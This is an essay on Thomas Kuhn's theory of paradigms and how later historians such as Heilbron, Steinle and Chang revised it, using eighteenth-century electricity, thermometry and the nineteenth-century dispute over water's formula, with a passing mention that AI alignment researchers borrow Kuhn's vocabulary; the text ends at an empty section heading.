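# Kuhn's Paradigms and the History of Science: What Later Historians Revised, and What It Means for AI Alignment

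## Kuhn's model and the parts of a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) trained as a physicist at Harvard, then became a historian and philosopher of science. His most famous work, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), proposed that the natural sciences generally grow through long stretches of settled research broken by occasional upheavals. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for what researchers share during the settled stretches. The book is one of the most cited academic works of all time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* (2004). It also helped begin what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* calls the historiographic revolution of the 1960s.

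Before Kuhn, most people pictured science as a growing stockpile, to which each generation added facts, laws and methods while removing errors. But historians were finding that they could not credit a discovery such as oxygen to one person or give it a single date, and that discarded views such as Aristotle's account of motion had been no less scientific in their time than current ones. Kuhn's model displaced the older picture because the history seemed to fit better with theories replacing one another than with knowledge accumulating. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, now use Kuhn's vocabulary for their own field.

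Kuhn got the idea of a paradigm from comparing disciplines. He spent 1958–59 at a research centre among social scientists, and their open disagreements about which problems and methods were legitimate surprised him. Physicists and chemists rarely disagreed about these things, yet he doubted that they had firmer answers. He decided that they had a stock of solved problems that everyone in the field accepted as models for further work. His historical evidence for the pattern came only from the physical sciences, partly because he knew those sciences best.

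### From competing schools to a new normal science

The pattern begins with a field in which no framework is yet generally accepted. Astronomy, the running example below, cannot illustrate this stage because its first firm paradigm dates from prehistory. Kuhn used the study of light before Newton. Some writers took light to be particles streaming from objects. Others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and still others invoked something that the eye gave off. Each school relied on the phenomena it could explain best, and made ad hoc additions to explain the rest or left them for later. Kuhn considered the members of these schools scientists, but each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and addressed much of his book to rival schools.

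This stage ends when one achievement draws most of the next generation away from its competitors. It has to be impressive enough to win a lasting following and open-ended enough to leave its followers plenty to do. It never explains everything, and Kuhn thought a paradigm's early success is mostly a promise of success. The older schools then lose their recruits, and the profession stops reading those who keep to the old views. Researchers who can take the foundations for granted begin to write short articles for one another instead of books for any educated reader. Ptolemy's *Almagest* long served as such a foundation in astronomy. It gave astronomers a way to compute the planets' positions by combining circular motions around a stationary earth.

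The research that follows, which Kuhn called normal science, solves puzzles within an accepted paradigm without questioning it. Kuhn divided this work into three kinds. Scientists measure more exactly the facts that the paradigm makes important, bring theory and observation into closer agreement, and work out how the paradigm applies where that is still unclear. He chose the word "puzzle" with jigsaws in mind. A jigsaw has an assured solution, so failure to find it reflects on the solver. It also has rules, so arranging the pieces into an attractive abstract picture does not solve it. Ptolemy's successors worked on puzzles in this sense. His system predicted the positions of the planets well but never perfectly, and for centuries astronomers adjusted its circles to try to remove the remaining discrepancies, without testing the premise that the earth was stationary.

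Some puzzles eventually resist solution and become anomalies, results that the accepted paradigm should explain but does not. A single anomaly settles very little, because every theory always has some. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the theory was sound and that the mathematics used to apply it had been wrong. Kuhn thought such patience necessary, because a community that gave up its framework at every anomaly would never develop it far enough, or learn it precisely enough, to find out where it fails.

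Some anomalies do more damage because they may touch a basic principle of the paradigm, block an application that people badly need, or outlast several generations of able researchers. A crisis is a period in which persistent anomalies make a community lose confidence in its paradigm. According to Kuhn, competing versions of the same theory multiply during a crisis, and researchers try almost anything, complain openly, and turn to philosophy and to arguments over fundamentals. He found such a crisis in astronomy by the early sixteenth century. The Ptolemaic system had grown in complexity much faster than in accuracy, and correcting it in one place tended to produce an error in another. Pressure for calendar reform made one of the old discrepancies, over the slow drift of the equinoxes, especially urgent. Copernicus complained in the preface to his book that his predecessors' astronomy resembled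 a monster more than a man, because it was assembled from limbs drawn after different models.

A crisis can end in three ways. Ordinary methods may solve the problem, the field may set it aside for a later generation with better tools, or a rival paradigm may appear and start a contest over its acceptance. On Kuhn's account, scientists drop a paradigm only when they accept another in its place, after comparing both with nature and with each other. A scientific revolution is an episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces an older one "in whole or in part". It can be so small that nobody outside a specialty of perhaps twenty-five people notices it.

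In Kuhn's argument, the crisis explains the timing of the shift to a sun-centred astronomy. Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, but Kuhn held that astronomers then had no reason to follow him, because earth-centred astronomy had no problem that a moving earth could solve. Copernicus's much later and more elaborate version was neither simpler nor more accurate than Ptolemy's system, but by then astronomy was in crisis. Even so, it won few converts for almost a century after his death. Johannes Kepler's planetary tables, far more accurate than any computed from Ptolemaic theory, were a major reason astronomers eventually changed their minds. The telescope also helped, particularly with people who were not astronomers. It revealed mountains on the moon and phases of Venus, which both fitted Copernicus's suggestion that the planets resemble the earth.

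A new normal science followed, with new puzzles. Astronomers built special telescopes to look for annual parallax, the small yearly shift in a star's apparent position that should occur if the earth moves around the sun. A convinced Ptolemaic astronomer, who believed the earth stood still, would have expected no such shift.

Kuhn did not think that the two sides in such a contest could settle it by proof. He called the obstacle incommensurability, the lack of a common measure by which two paradigms could be fully compared, and he gave several reasons for it. The two sides may disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory of motion because it stated that bodies attract one another without explaining why. The two sides may also use the same words differently. Part of what Copernicus's opponents meant by "earth" was a fixed position,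 so a moving earth was close to nonsense until the meanings of both "earth" and "motion" had shifted. Finally, scientists with different training see different things when they look in the same direction, so one sees a constrained falling body where another sees a pendulum. Kuhn admitted that he could not explain this third reason further.

Argument can still persuade scientists, as can a solution to the problem that caused the crisis, a startling prediction that comes true, or a theory's neatness. But Kuhn held that a scientist can't move to the new view step by step. He compared the change to the switch between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the same drawing. It may take some time, but the scientist either adopts the new view as a whole or keeps the old one. The community changes more slowly, as individuals convert a few at a time and the last opponents die.

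### Twenty-one senses of one word

The word "paradigm" carries most of the weight in this account, and in 1962 it had no stable meaning. The best-known complaint came from a sympathetic reader, Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit. Masterman (2014), in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, an essay that first appeared in print in 1970 and went online in 2014, began from the "multiple definitions" in Kuhn's book. She found at least 21 of them, as Okunauskas (2015), in *Thomo S. Kuhno mokslo paradigmų klasifikacija pagal Margaret Masterman interpretaciją*, recounts, and sorted them into three groups. (Kuhn himself gave her count as twenty-two.)

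In the metaphysical group, a paradigm is a set of beliefs, a map, or a new way of seeing. The sociological group includes a recognised scientific achievement and an accepted judicial decision. Kuhn had compared a paradigm to such a decision because later workers extend it to new cases. The third group consists of constructs or artefacts, and UIA's *Paradigm* lists an actual textbook or classic work among them.

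Masterman also pointed out that Kuhn never treats a paradigm, in any of these main senses, as the same thing as a scientific theory. In a passage that the blog Vridar (2022) reproduces, she describes the metaphysical paradigm as much wider than a theory and the sociological one as a set of observable habits that exists before there is any theory. The construct paradigm can be less than a theory, even a single piece of apparatus, as long as it lets people solve puzzles. She considered this last sense the philosophically important one. If a field can do research with a device or a worked example before it has a theory, a historian who looks only for shared theories will miss what unites its researchers.

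Kuhn answered in a Postscript written in 1969 for the second edition. He attributed most of the variety to careless style. Newton's laws, for example, appear in the book sometimes as a paradigm and sometimes as part of one. He thought that correcting such inconsistencies would leave two distinct uses. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that a scientific community shares and that guides its research. In the narrow sense, it is one part of that collection, a model solution that others copy. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, notes that Kuhn continued to criticize the broad use and his own decision to let the word stand for "the whole bloody tradition".

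The book's definition of a paradigm was also circular, because it defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares and a community as the people who share a paradigm. Kuhn now proposed to identify the community first, by looking at which scientists attend the same specialist conferences, exchange drafts and cite each other, and then ask what its members have in common. He expected a typical community to have about a hundred people.

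### The disciplinary matrix

Kuhn introduced the term "disciplinary matrix" for the broad sense of "paradigm". He chose "disciplinary" because the practitioners of a discipline share it, and "matrix" because it consists of ordered elements of different sorts. He named four of these elements and did not claim that the list was complete.

Symbolic generalizations are statements that members of the group use without dispute and can easily put into logical or mathematical form. Examples are Newton's second law, f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration), and the chemists' rule that elements combine in constant proportions by weight. Such statements give the group a starting point for calculation. Many of them also work partly as definitions, and Kuhn observed that scientists can't correct a definition bit by bit, as they can a law. To accept Ohm's law, which relates electric current to voltage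 and resistance, physicists had to change what they meant by "current" and "resistance", and Kuhn explained the fierce early opposition to the law in this way.

Models range from convictions about what the world contains to convenient analogies. One such conviction is that heat is the kinetic energy of the parts of a body. An example of an analogy is treating the molecules of a gas as tiny billiard balls in random motion, which physicists may do without believing that molecules are really like that. The members of a group draw on their models for the analogies they consider acceptable and for a sense of what would count as an explanation. Kuhn allowed that members need not share every model. Chemists in the early nineteenth century used the same laws of combining weights while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

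Values are the standards by which scientists judge results and whole theories. Predictions should be accurate, and theories should be simple, consistent, and compatible with other accepted theories. Different communities share these values more widely than they share laws or models, but people who hold the same value can apply it differently. Einstein found the inconsistency of the early quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected normal work to remove it. Kuhn regarded such variation as useful to the community because it spreads risk among its members. Research would stop if everyone treated every anomaly as a crisis, but there would be few or no revolutions if nobody ever did.

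In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem from which scientists learn how to solve new ones. Every physics student studies the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and planetary orbits. Kuhn thought exemplars were the most original and least understood part of his book, because philosophers had usually assumed that students first learn a theory and then practise applying it. He argued that f = ma is more of a sketch than a law ready for use. For a freely falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and s the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum of length l at angle θ it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for a gyroscope it takes a form a beginner would hardly recognise. The law comes with no rule for producing these versions. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not solve the problems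 at the end of it. They get past this by learning to see a new problem as like one they have already solved.

Research proceeds in the same way, and Kuhn illustrated this with a sequence of three solutions. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on another, and he learned to see a pendulum with its weight concentrated at a point as the same situation. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of such point pendulums. He reasoned that if the bonds between them were released in mid-swing, each would rise separately, but their common centre of gravity would rise only to the height from which it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli applied this reasoning to water flowing from a hole in a tank. He calculated the speed of the jet by comparing how far the centre of gravity of all the water falls in an instant with how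 far its particles would rise if each moved upward separately. The principle "actual descent equals potential ascent" covers all three cases, but the words mean almost nothing to someone who has not worked through the problems.

### Five historical claims

Read as history, the model makes five claims that past cases can support or contradict.

1. A field matures by acquiring a shared paradigm. Before that it has competing schools, and afterwards usually one community with a common foundation, although Kuhn conceded in 1969 that the early schools have paradigms of their own and that the transition changes the kind of paradigm.

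2. A mature field has one paradigm at a time. Kuhn accepted that two could sometimes coexist peacefully, but thought the circumstances rare. Where rival schools do appear in a mature science, he expected their competition to end quickly.

3. The parts of a paradigm form a package. A scientist in training takes in theory, methods and standards together, "usually in an inextricable mixture", and when the paradigm changes, the standards for problems and solutions usually shift with it. The Postscript separates the components for analysis, but Kuhn still held that they "form a whole and function together".

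4. Crisis comes before replacement. In 1962 Kuhn treated crises as a necessary precondition for new theories. By 1969 he was content to call them the usual prelude to a revolution, and he added that a new instrument or law from one specialty can cause the crisis in another.

5. Old and new paradigms cannot be fully compared. Kuhn's claim is that communication between their supporters is partial. He did not say that it is impossible, and in the Postscript he likened the two groups to speakers of different languages, who face a problem of translation.

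## How a field gets its first shared framework

Kuhn's claim that a field matures by acquiring a shared paradigm depends on his account of research before that point. Kuhn (1962) argued in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science* that without a paradigm, or at least a candidate for one, every fact that might bear on a subject looks equally relevant. Early fact-gathering is therefore nearly random, and people collect whatever is easily available from casual observation or from crafts such as medicine and metalworking. His examples were the seventeenth-century natural histories that followed Francis Bacon's plan. Their entries on heat listed heating by mixture, which later proved informative, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which remained too complicated for any theory to explain. They also left out details that later mattered. Hardly any early account of electricity mentions that chaff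 flies to a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off, because the bounce seemed mechanical.

Kuhn thought this confusion usually ends when one of several competing schools wins. His fullest example was eighteenth-century research on electricity, which later historians have revised more than almost any other example in the book.

### Rival schools and the Leyden jar

According to Kuhn, there were almost as many views of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century as there were important experimenters. The experimenters read one another's work, and most believed that nature consists of particles in motion, but their theories were only loosely alike. Some took attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing as the basic facts. They explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had discovered in 1729. A smaller group treated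 attraction and repulsion as equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. Others began with conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through bodies, but they had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

Several electricians tried to bottle electricity because they thought of it as a fluid, and in the 1740s at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar. An early jar was a glass vessel of water with a wire running in through the neck. The experimenter held the glass in one hand, charged the wire from an electrical machine, and got a violent shock on touching the wire with the other hand. Kuhn remarked that a person exploring nature at random might never have found such a device. His example therefore limits his claim about randomness. The compilers of natural histories may have gathered facts almost at random, but the rival schools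 used their theories to direct their research, which led to a major discovery before the field had a common paradigm.

Benjamin Franklin explained the jar with a single fluid. A body with more than its normal share of the fluid is "plus", and one with less is "minus". Charging the jar adds fluid to the inside and drives an equal amount off the outside, through the experimenter's hand and into the ground, so a charged jar holds no more fluid in total than an uncharged one. The fluid can't cross the glass, so the surplus and the shortage stay on opposite sides until a conductor joins them and the fluid flows round to restore the balance. Riskin, in *Poor Richard's Leyden Jar*, quotes a letter of 1 September 1747 in which Franklin marvelled at the two states "combined and balanced in this miraculous bottle". Heilbron (1999), in *From horsehair to lightning rods*, credits Franklin with discovering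 a new conservation law by analogy.

Kuhn considered this success the most effective argument for Franklin's theory, which then became the field's paradigm. The theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, since it is hard to see how a lack of fluid could push anything. But electricians could now stop arguing over fundamentals, build special equipment and study selected effects in detail. The older schools died out. Kuhn's evidence for this included Franklin's own memoirs, which are not a neutral source. Franklin wrote that the abbé Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent, "lived to see himself the last of his Sect" apart from one disciple.

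### Franklin as one stage among several

John Heilbron was Kuhn's student, and Kuhn thanked him for an unpublished paper that supplied some of the detail about the rival schools. Heilbron later wrote the standard history, *Electricity in the 17th and 18th Centuries* (1979). According to UC Press's description, the book traces the change from effluvia, the streams of fine matter that rubbed bodies supposedly gave off, to measurable quantities such as charge, capacity and tension. It also describes how humidity and the peculiarities of glass gave early electricians inconsistent results. Unreliable apparatus may therefore have caused some of the disagreement that Kuhn attributed to the lack of a paradigm.

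Historians have moved away from Kuhn's version of the episode. *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), a review in the journal *Endeavour*, reports that they still think Franklin's ideas important but now see them as one stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution in electrical theory. Some of Franklin's contemporaries seem to have seen him similarly. Heilbron (1976), in *Franklin's physics*, notes that they called him the "Kepler of Electricity" and reserved the comparison with Newton for Alessandro Volta. A nickname is thin evidence, but this one suggests that the great synthesis came well after Franklin.

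The Leyden jar remained hard to explain. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell observed that electrical theory advanced most through the phenomena of induction, in which a charged body affects another without touching it, and that Franklin had added least to these. Electricians at first explained induction by "atmospheres" of electrical matter around charged bodies, but an atmosphere could account for the jar only if it passed through glass. A later account did better, and Whewell relates that its supporters confirmed it by charging a plate of air and getting a shock from it. Kuhn could accept all of this, since he never required a paradigm to explain everything. But it makes Franklin's victory look less decisive, because theorists were still rebuilding the explanation that was supposed to have won the field.

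Electricians also disagreed about what electricity was. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two fluids instead of one, and the question remained open into the nineteenth century. Kuhn thought this dispute supported his account. He pointed out that both camps decided no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and that both continued to benefit from Franklin's theory. This is a fair reply, but it means that electricians shared a set of rules about two opposite electrical states and when bodies in those states attract or repel, rather than a theory of what electricity was. Those rules came from experiments done in Paris more than a decade before Franklin took up the subject.

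### Dufay's two electricities

Charles Dufay (1698–1739) was a chemist at the Paris Academy of Sciences who also ran the royal botanical garden. He worked intensely on electricity for about eighteen months and published six papers on it. The field had no agreed theory when he entered it, but it had a standard instrument, a hollow glass tube about a metre long that Francis Hauksbee had introduced. Rubbing the tube produced electrical effects far more reliably than earlier methods had.

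Since William Gilbert's work in 1600, researchers had kept two lists, one of materials that attract small objects after rubbing and one of materials that don't. Dufay tested every substance he could get, including many from the garden's collections. Earlier workers had noticed that dryness and warmth help, so he made his samples extremely dry and hot, and one material after another moved from the second list to the first. He concluded that everything that can be rubbed becomes electric, except metals, and that every body can acquire electricity from another, with the possible exception of flame. This ended the long search for new electrical materials and made electricity a general property of matter.

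Repulsion was harder to study. Several people had reported it, but others replied that these observers were seeing several attractions at once. Dufay changed the surroundings until he could rule that out, and he kept a scrap of gold leaf hovering above the tube. He then varied how and how strongly he electrified the bodies, their size and material, the distance between them, and what they rested on. The results stayed confusing, and he found only one limited rule: an electrified body attracts an unelectrified one until the second picks up electricity from the first, after which the two repel.

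The break came when he brought a third electrified body near the floating leaf. A piece of glass repelled the leaf, as he expected, but a piece of copal, a hard resin, attracted it. Dufay wrote that this disconcerted him enormously. He followed up the dependence on material and ended with a radical proposal, that there are two electricities, one typical of glass and the other of resin. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract. With this distinction he could make sense of all his own results on attraction and repulsion and those of other researchers as well. (He also thought that the material of a body alone fixes which kind it acquires. Later work showed that it depends on what rubs it too.)

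Dufay knew the theories about effluvia and deliberately left them aside. He thought no one could look for causes until someone had reduced the mass of experiments to a few simple principles. His colleagues accepted his distinction between two electricities with almost no debate. Pieter van Musschenbroek's influential textbook of 1739 presented the two electricities as a lesson of experience, and by 1744 another textbook included them in the definition of electricity. Franklin renamed Dufay's two states "plus" and "minus" and offered a physical explanation of them.

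The historian Friedrich Steinle calls work of this kind exploratory experimentation. *Entering New Fields* describes it as experimentation that is not driven by a specific theory and is typical of periods when researchers lack a theory, or even a set of concepts, for their results. They change one condition after another to find out which ones matter, and look for regularities. If they find none using the old categories, they try new ones. This is much more systematic than random collecting, even though it needs no paradigm in Kuhn's sense.

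Steinle took part of this picture from Ludwik Fleck, an immunologist whose little-known 1935 monograph Kuhn credited with anticipating many of his own ideas. Steinle (2002), *Challenging Established Concepts*, opens with a passage in which Fleck remarks that experiments are less well defined the newer a field is, and become sharper as earlier experiments and decisions accumulate. Kuhn would have agreed with much of that. He had written that nobody can interpret a natural history without some implicit body of belief, and Dufay inherited both the glass tube and the idea that attraction was the mark of electricity. But Dufay later revised the categories he started with, which is hard to explain if prior belief alone guides research.

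Other philosophers doubt how much the notion explains. Beauchemin and Staley note that Jutta Schickore has criticized the whole discussion, and they ask whether exploratory practices help to justify scientific claims, and if so how. In Dufay's case they seem to have helped, because his distinction held up under variations that the older vocabulary could not handle. It then proved useful in daily practice, for instance in choosing materials for electrical machines.

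This sort of exploration is also common in mature sciences. Wilhelm Röntgen worked this way in the first weeks after he noticed X-rays in 1895. After Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller discovered high-temperature superconductivity in 1986, laboratories spent years varying the composition of materials because the existing theory of superconductors gave them little help. So we can't infer much about a field's maturity from a period of research without a guiding theory.

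### Measuring temperature without a theory of heat

Researchers studying electricity agreed on concepts before they agreed on causes. Something similar happened with standards of measurement in the history of the thermometer, which also raises the puzzle of how researchers can establish a standard in the first place. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructed this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

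A thermometer shows the volume of a liquid or the pressure of a gas, and the user infers the temperature using a rule that links it to that volume or pressure. Testing the rule would require comparing the thermometer's readings with the true temperatures, which only a thermometer can supply. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course slides on Chang's book, gives his general form of the problem. A scientist who wants to measure a quantity X that cannot be observed directly must infer it from an observable quantity Y, using a law X = f(Y). But nobody can discover or check f by experiment without already knowing values of X. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws).

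Fixed points were an obvious place to start. If melting ice and boiling water always have the same temperatures, instrument makers can mark them 0 and 100 and divide the space between. But water can be heated well past its usual boiling point without boiling, so experimenters had to find ways to get a steady boiling point, such as placing the thermometer in the steam. Two fixed points also don't determine the readings between them. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26, although all three agree at 0 and 100.

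In 1772 the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid made the best thermometer. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated the temperature each mixture should reach. In a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc concluded that nature had provided it for making thermometers. However, his calculation assumed that a given quantity of water needs the same amount of heat for each extra degree, which he could not check without a thermometer he already trusted.

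Theories of heat did not help De Luc. Most theorists of the time held that heat was a substance, caloric, but they disagreed on how it behaved. In 1803 René-Just Haüy, working from Antoine Lavoisier's version, argued that mixtures must really be cooler than De Luc had calculated. In 1808 John Dalton, who followed William Irvine's version, argued that they must be hotter.

Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to argue for using air in thermometers instead. He took the pressure of a gas to be P = K₁ρ²c² and its temperature to be T = K₂ρc², where ρ is the density of the gas, c is the free caloric in each molecule, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates c and gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Since density is inversely proportional to volume, the volume at constant pressure is proportional to temperature, as a perfect thermometer requires. Both starting equations, however,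 were assumptions about caloric, which nobody could observe.

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set all such theories aside. He asked only whether instruments of the same type agree, a property he called comparability. He needed to assume only that a real physical property can't have two different values in the same situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. So whatever heat is, if two mercury thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong.

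Mercury thermometers failed Regnault's test because those made with different kinds of glass agreed at 100 degrees but diverged at higher temperatures. When his air thermometer stood at 350, a mercury thermometer in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 and one in ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers passed. Regnault filled two of them to different starting pressures, about 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to nearly 340. This agreement did not extend to all gases, since a thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees by 320. Regnault decided to use only the air thermometer above 100 degrees.

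Chang acknowledges that the test had limits. It might have approved several types of thermometer that disagreed with one another, or none at all. It did not show that air expands evenly with temperature, a limit NYU also records, and it covered only fairly low temperatures. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus to correct for the small amount of air in its connecting tubes, but this was harmless because the correction was small and he tested the final readings. Someone still had to judge when agreement was good enough. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that one could always think of another condition to vary, and that deciding when to stop took trained judgement.

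Chang calls the larger process epistemic iteration. Researchers begin with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. For temperature, the first standard was bodily sensation. People trusted early thermoscopes, which show that something has become hotter or colder but give no numbers, because the instruments mostly agreed with what people felt. They could then use thermoscopes to correct their senses. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but a thermoscope shows that the water itself is the same. Thermoscopes in turn helped researchers find fixed points, which they used to make numerical thermometers, and Regnault could then sort these by comparability. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, continued the sequence by proposing an absolute temperature scale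 based on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. He calculated it from Regnault's observations, which had been made without a theoretical definition of temperature.

Kuhn placed the first paradigm in the study of heat with Joseph Black, in the middle of the eighteenth century. Much of this history came later, so a defender of Kuhn could count Regnault's patient measurements as normal science. That makes Regnault a poor example of work in a field with no paradigm. Even so, researchers settled on a standard while the theories of heat around them conflicted, and Regnault did this by making his test independent of those theories. The earlier steps, from sensation to thermoscope to the first fixed points, do belong to the period before Black.

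### Kuhn's correction

In the 1962 preface, Kuhn called his division between the periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic". He wrote that each early school is guided by something much like a paradigm, and that merely having one is not quite enough for maturity. In the 1969 Postscript, he made it his official position that every scientific community has a paradigm, and that a field matures when it gets one that picks out challenging puzzles, supplies clues to solving them, and gives a clever researcher good reason to expect success.

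Kuhn's revised account fits the history of electricity better than his original one. Nollet and the believers in effluvia had theories, instruments and favourite experiments, so it would be strange to say they had no framework. They lacked solved problems that the whole field would copy, which Kuhn later called exemplars. But the revision also weakens his claim, because if every community has a paradigm, having one can't explain why some fields advance faster than others. The explanation now depends entirely on the paradigm's capacity to generate solvable puzzles, and it is circular unless historians can find signs of that capacity other than the field's later success.

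The correction doesn't explain why agreement comes about at all. Kuhn found it surprising that the early divergences in a science ever largely disappear, and he usually credited the triumph of one school. He also associated specialist journals and societies with a group's first acceptance of a paradigm. The historian Adrian Wilson puts more weight on institutions. He proposes that eighteenth-century natural philosophy, including the study of electricity, advanced because new institutions and especially publications created an international community, whose members kept refining their questions and techniques in light of their experimental results. On that account, researchers could converge without any school winning. The two explanations are partly compatible, and the history of electricity has elements of both, since Dufay's distinction spread through textbooks with little resistance, while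 Franklin's supporters had to overcome opposition.

Kuhn was right that electricians argued less about fundamentals in 1780 than in 1740, and that people who share a starting point can do more detailed work. There is much less evidence that they got their starting point all at once. Electricians first shared an instrument, then a distinction between two electricities, then Franklin's plus-and-minus accounting of charge, and they still disagreed about how many fluids there were. People studying heat agreed on fixed points for the thermometer long before they agreed on what heat was. A historian dating a field's first shared framework therefore has to specify which part of it they mean.

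## Whether a mature science has one paradigm at a time

Kuhn thought that a mature science has one paradigm at a time and benefits from this. A settled foundation lets scientists do detailed work, which eventually uncovers the anomalies that bring the paradigm down. If a mature science did well for decades with several frameworks at once, both claims would be in doubt.

Chemistry after Antoine Lavoisier may have been a mature science with more than one paradigm. Kuhn listed Lavoisier's textbook among the achievements that had served as paradigms, so by his standard the field was mature. Yet chemists argued for half a century about the formula of water, a dispute Hasok Chang describes in his book *Is Water H2O?*. In *Water*, a lecture based on the book, Chang (2012) argues that several systems of chemistry coexisted and flourished in this period, although Kuhn's account leads us to expect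 only one.

### The formula of water

John Dalton published his atomic theory in 1808. Chemists already knew that hydrogen and oxygen always combine in a ratio of about 1 to 8 by weight (in rounded modern numbers). If a molecule of water has one atom of each, an oxygen atom must weigh 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom must weigh 16 times as much as each hydrogen atom. A chemist could work out the formula from the atomic weights, or the atomic weights from the formula, but in 1808 nobody knew either. Dalton chose a formula by a rule of simplicity. Water was the only compound of hydrogen and oxygen he knew, so he assumed that it had the simplest possible formula, HO, though he admitted that he could not be certain.

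More weighing would not have helped. In a note to the book's chapter on the subject, *HO or H2O?*, Chang explains how to turn any consistent set of atomic weights into another that is just as consistent, by halving the weight of one element and doubling the number of its atoms in every formula. If oxygen weighs 8 instead of 16, for instance, the modern formulas for water and carbon dioxide become H2O2 and CO4.

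Chemists used several such sets for much of the century. The three below come from Leopold Gmelin, Jöns Jacob Berzelius and Charles Gerhardt, and all three are scaled so that a hydrogen atom weighs 1.

| Chemist | Weight of oxygen | Weight of silver | Water | Silver oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmelin | 8 | 108 | HO | AgO |
| Berzelius (1826) | 16 | 216 | H2O | AgO |
| Gerhardt | 16 | 108 | H4O2 | Ag2O |

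On all three, water has 8 parts of oxygen to 1 of hydrogen by weight, and silver oxide has 108 parts of silver to 8 of oxygen. The chemists agreed about everything they could weigh, even though they disagreed about the atoms.

Amedeo Avogadro had argued for H2O soon after Dalton's book appeared, using volumes instead of weights. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac had found that two volumes of hydrogen gas combine with one of oxygen. If equal volumes of all gases contain equal numbers of particles, then water has two particles of hydrogen for each particle of oxygen. But the same reasoning predicts one volume of steam, and experiments gave two. Avogadro answered that each particle of hydrogen or oxygen gas is a pair of atoms, and that the pairs split up in the reaction. Modern notation writes this as 2H2 + O2 → 2H2O.

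Most chemists thought this was arbitrary. They wanted to know why two atoms of the same element would stick together and why, if two could, three or more did not. Many also believed that the attraction between positive and negative atoms holds compounds together, so two oxygen atoms, both negative, ought to repel each other. Jean-Baptiste Dumas's work on vapour densities seemed to add to the difficulty, since it pointed to molecules with four atoms of phosphorus or six of sulphur.

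### Five systems of practice

Chang divides the chemists of this period among five systems of practice. He defines a system of practice as a coherent set of scientific activities that people pursue for shared aims. Because it includes what they do in the laboratory as well as what they believe, he thinks it is closer to Kuhn's idea of a paradigm than to a theory.

Dalton had been interested in the shapes and sizes of atoms and the mechanical forces between them, but chemists in the weight-only system kept only the weights. They used chemical analysis, which measures how much of each element a compound contains, to find the relative weight of each kind of atom. Analysis gave them a compound's composition by weight, but they needed a convention such as Dalton's rule to work out its formula. They did little to explain why substances react.

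The electrochemical dualists, whose leading figure was Berzelius, valued explanation most. They used the newly invented battery to break compounds apart and ranked the elements by the electrode at which each tended to appear. They could then say which of two elements was more positive and explain a reaction as the attraction of opposite charges. They had more trouble with organic compounds, in which chlorine, a strongly negative element, can replace hydrogen, a positive one.

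Avogadro's followers wanted to know the real properties of atoms and molecules. In what Chang calls the physical volume–weight system, they measured both the weights and the volumes of gases, and they defended the assumption that equal volumes contain equal numbers of molecules. Chemists who accepted this assumption could settle the formula of water, but few accepted it.

Chang thinks disappointment with this approach helped turn an influential group of organic chemists towards classification. In the substitution–type system, which Dumas led, chemists sorted organic compounds into types modelled on simple inorganic substances such as water and ammonia. They replaced one part of a molecule with something else and compared the product with the original. This could settle which compounds belong together. It could also settle how many replaceable parts a molecule has, which became important later.

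Many early type chemists denied that their formulas were pictures of molecules, but chemists in the geometric–structural system wanted such pictures and tried to work out how atoms are arranged in space. They often took their ideas from the study of crystals, a tradition much older than Dalton's theory. Crystals gave them evidence about how particles might be packed, though not a direct count of the atoms in a molecule.

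The dispute over whether water was HO or H2O did little damage because much of this work could continue without an answer. An analyst who wrote HO could use the measurements of one who wrote H2O by adjusting the formulas, as in Chang's recipe. A type chemist could prepare a new compound and assign it to a family while doubting that atoms existed. Each group had tied the word "atom" to something it could do in a laboratory (weighing, counting or sorting), so it could tell whether its own work was succeeding.

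### How chemists came to agree

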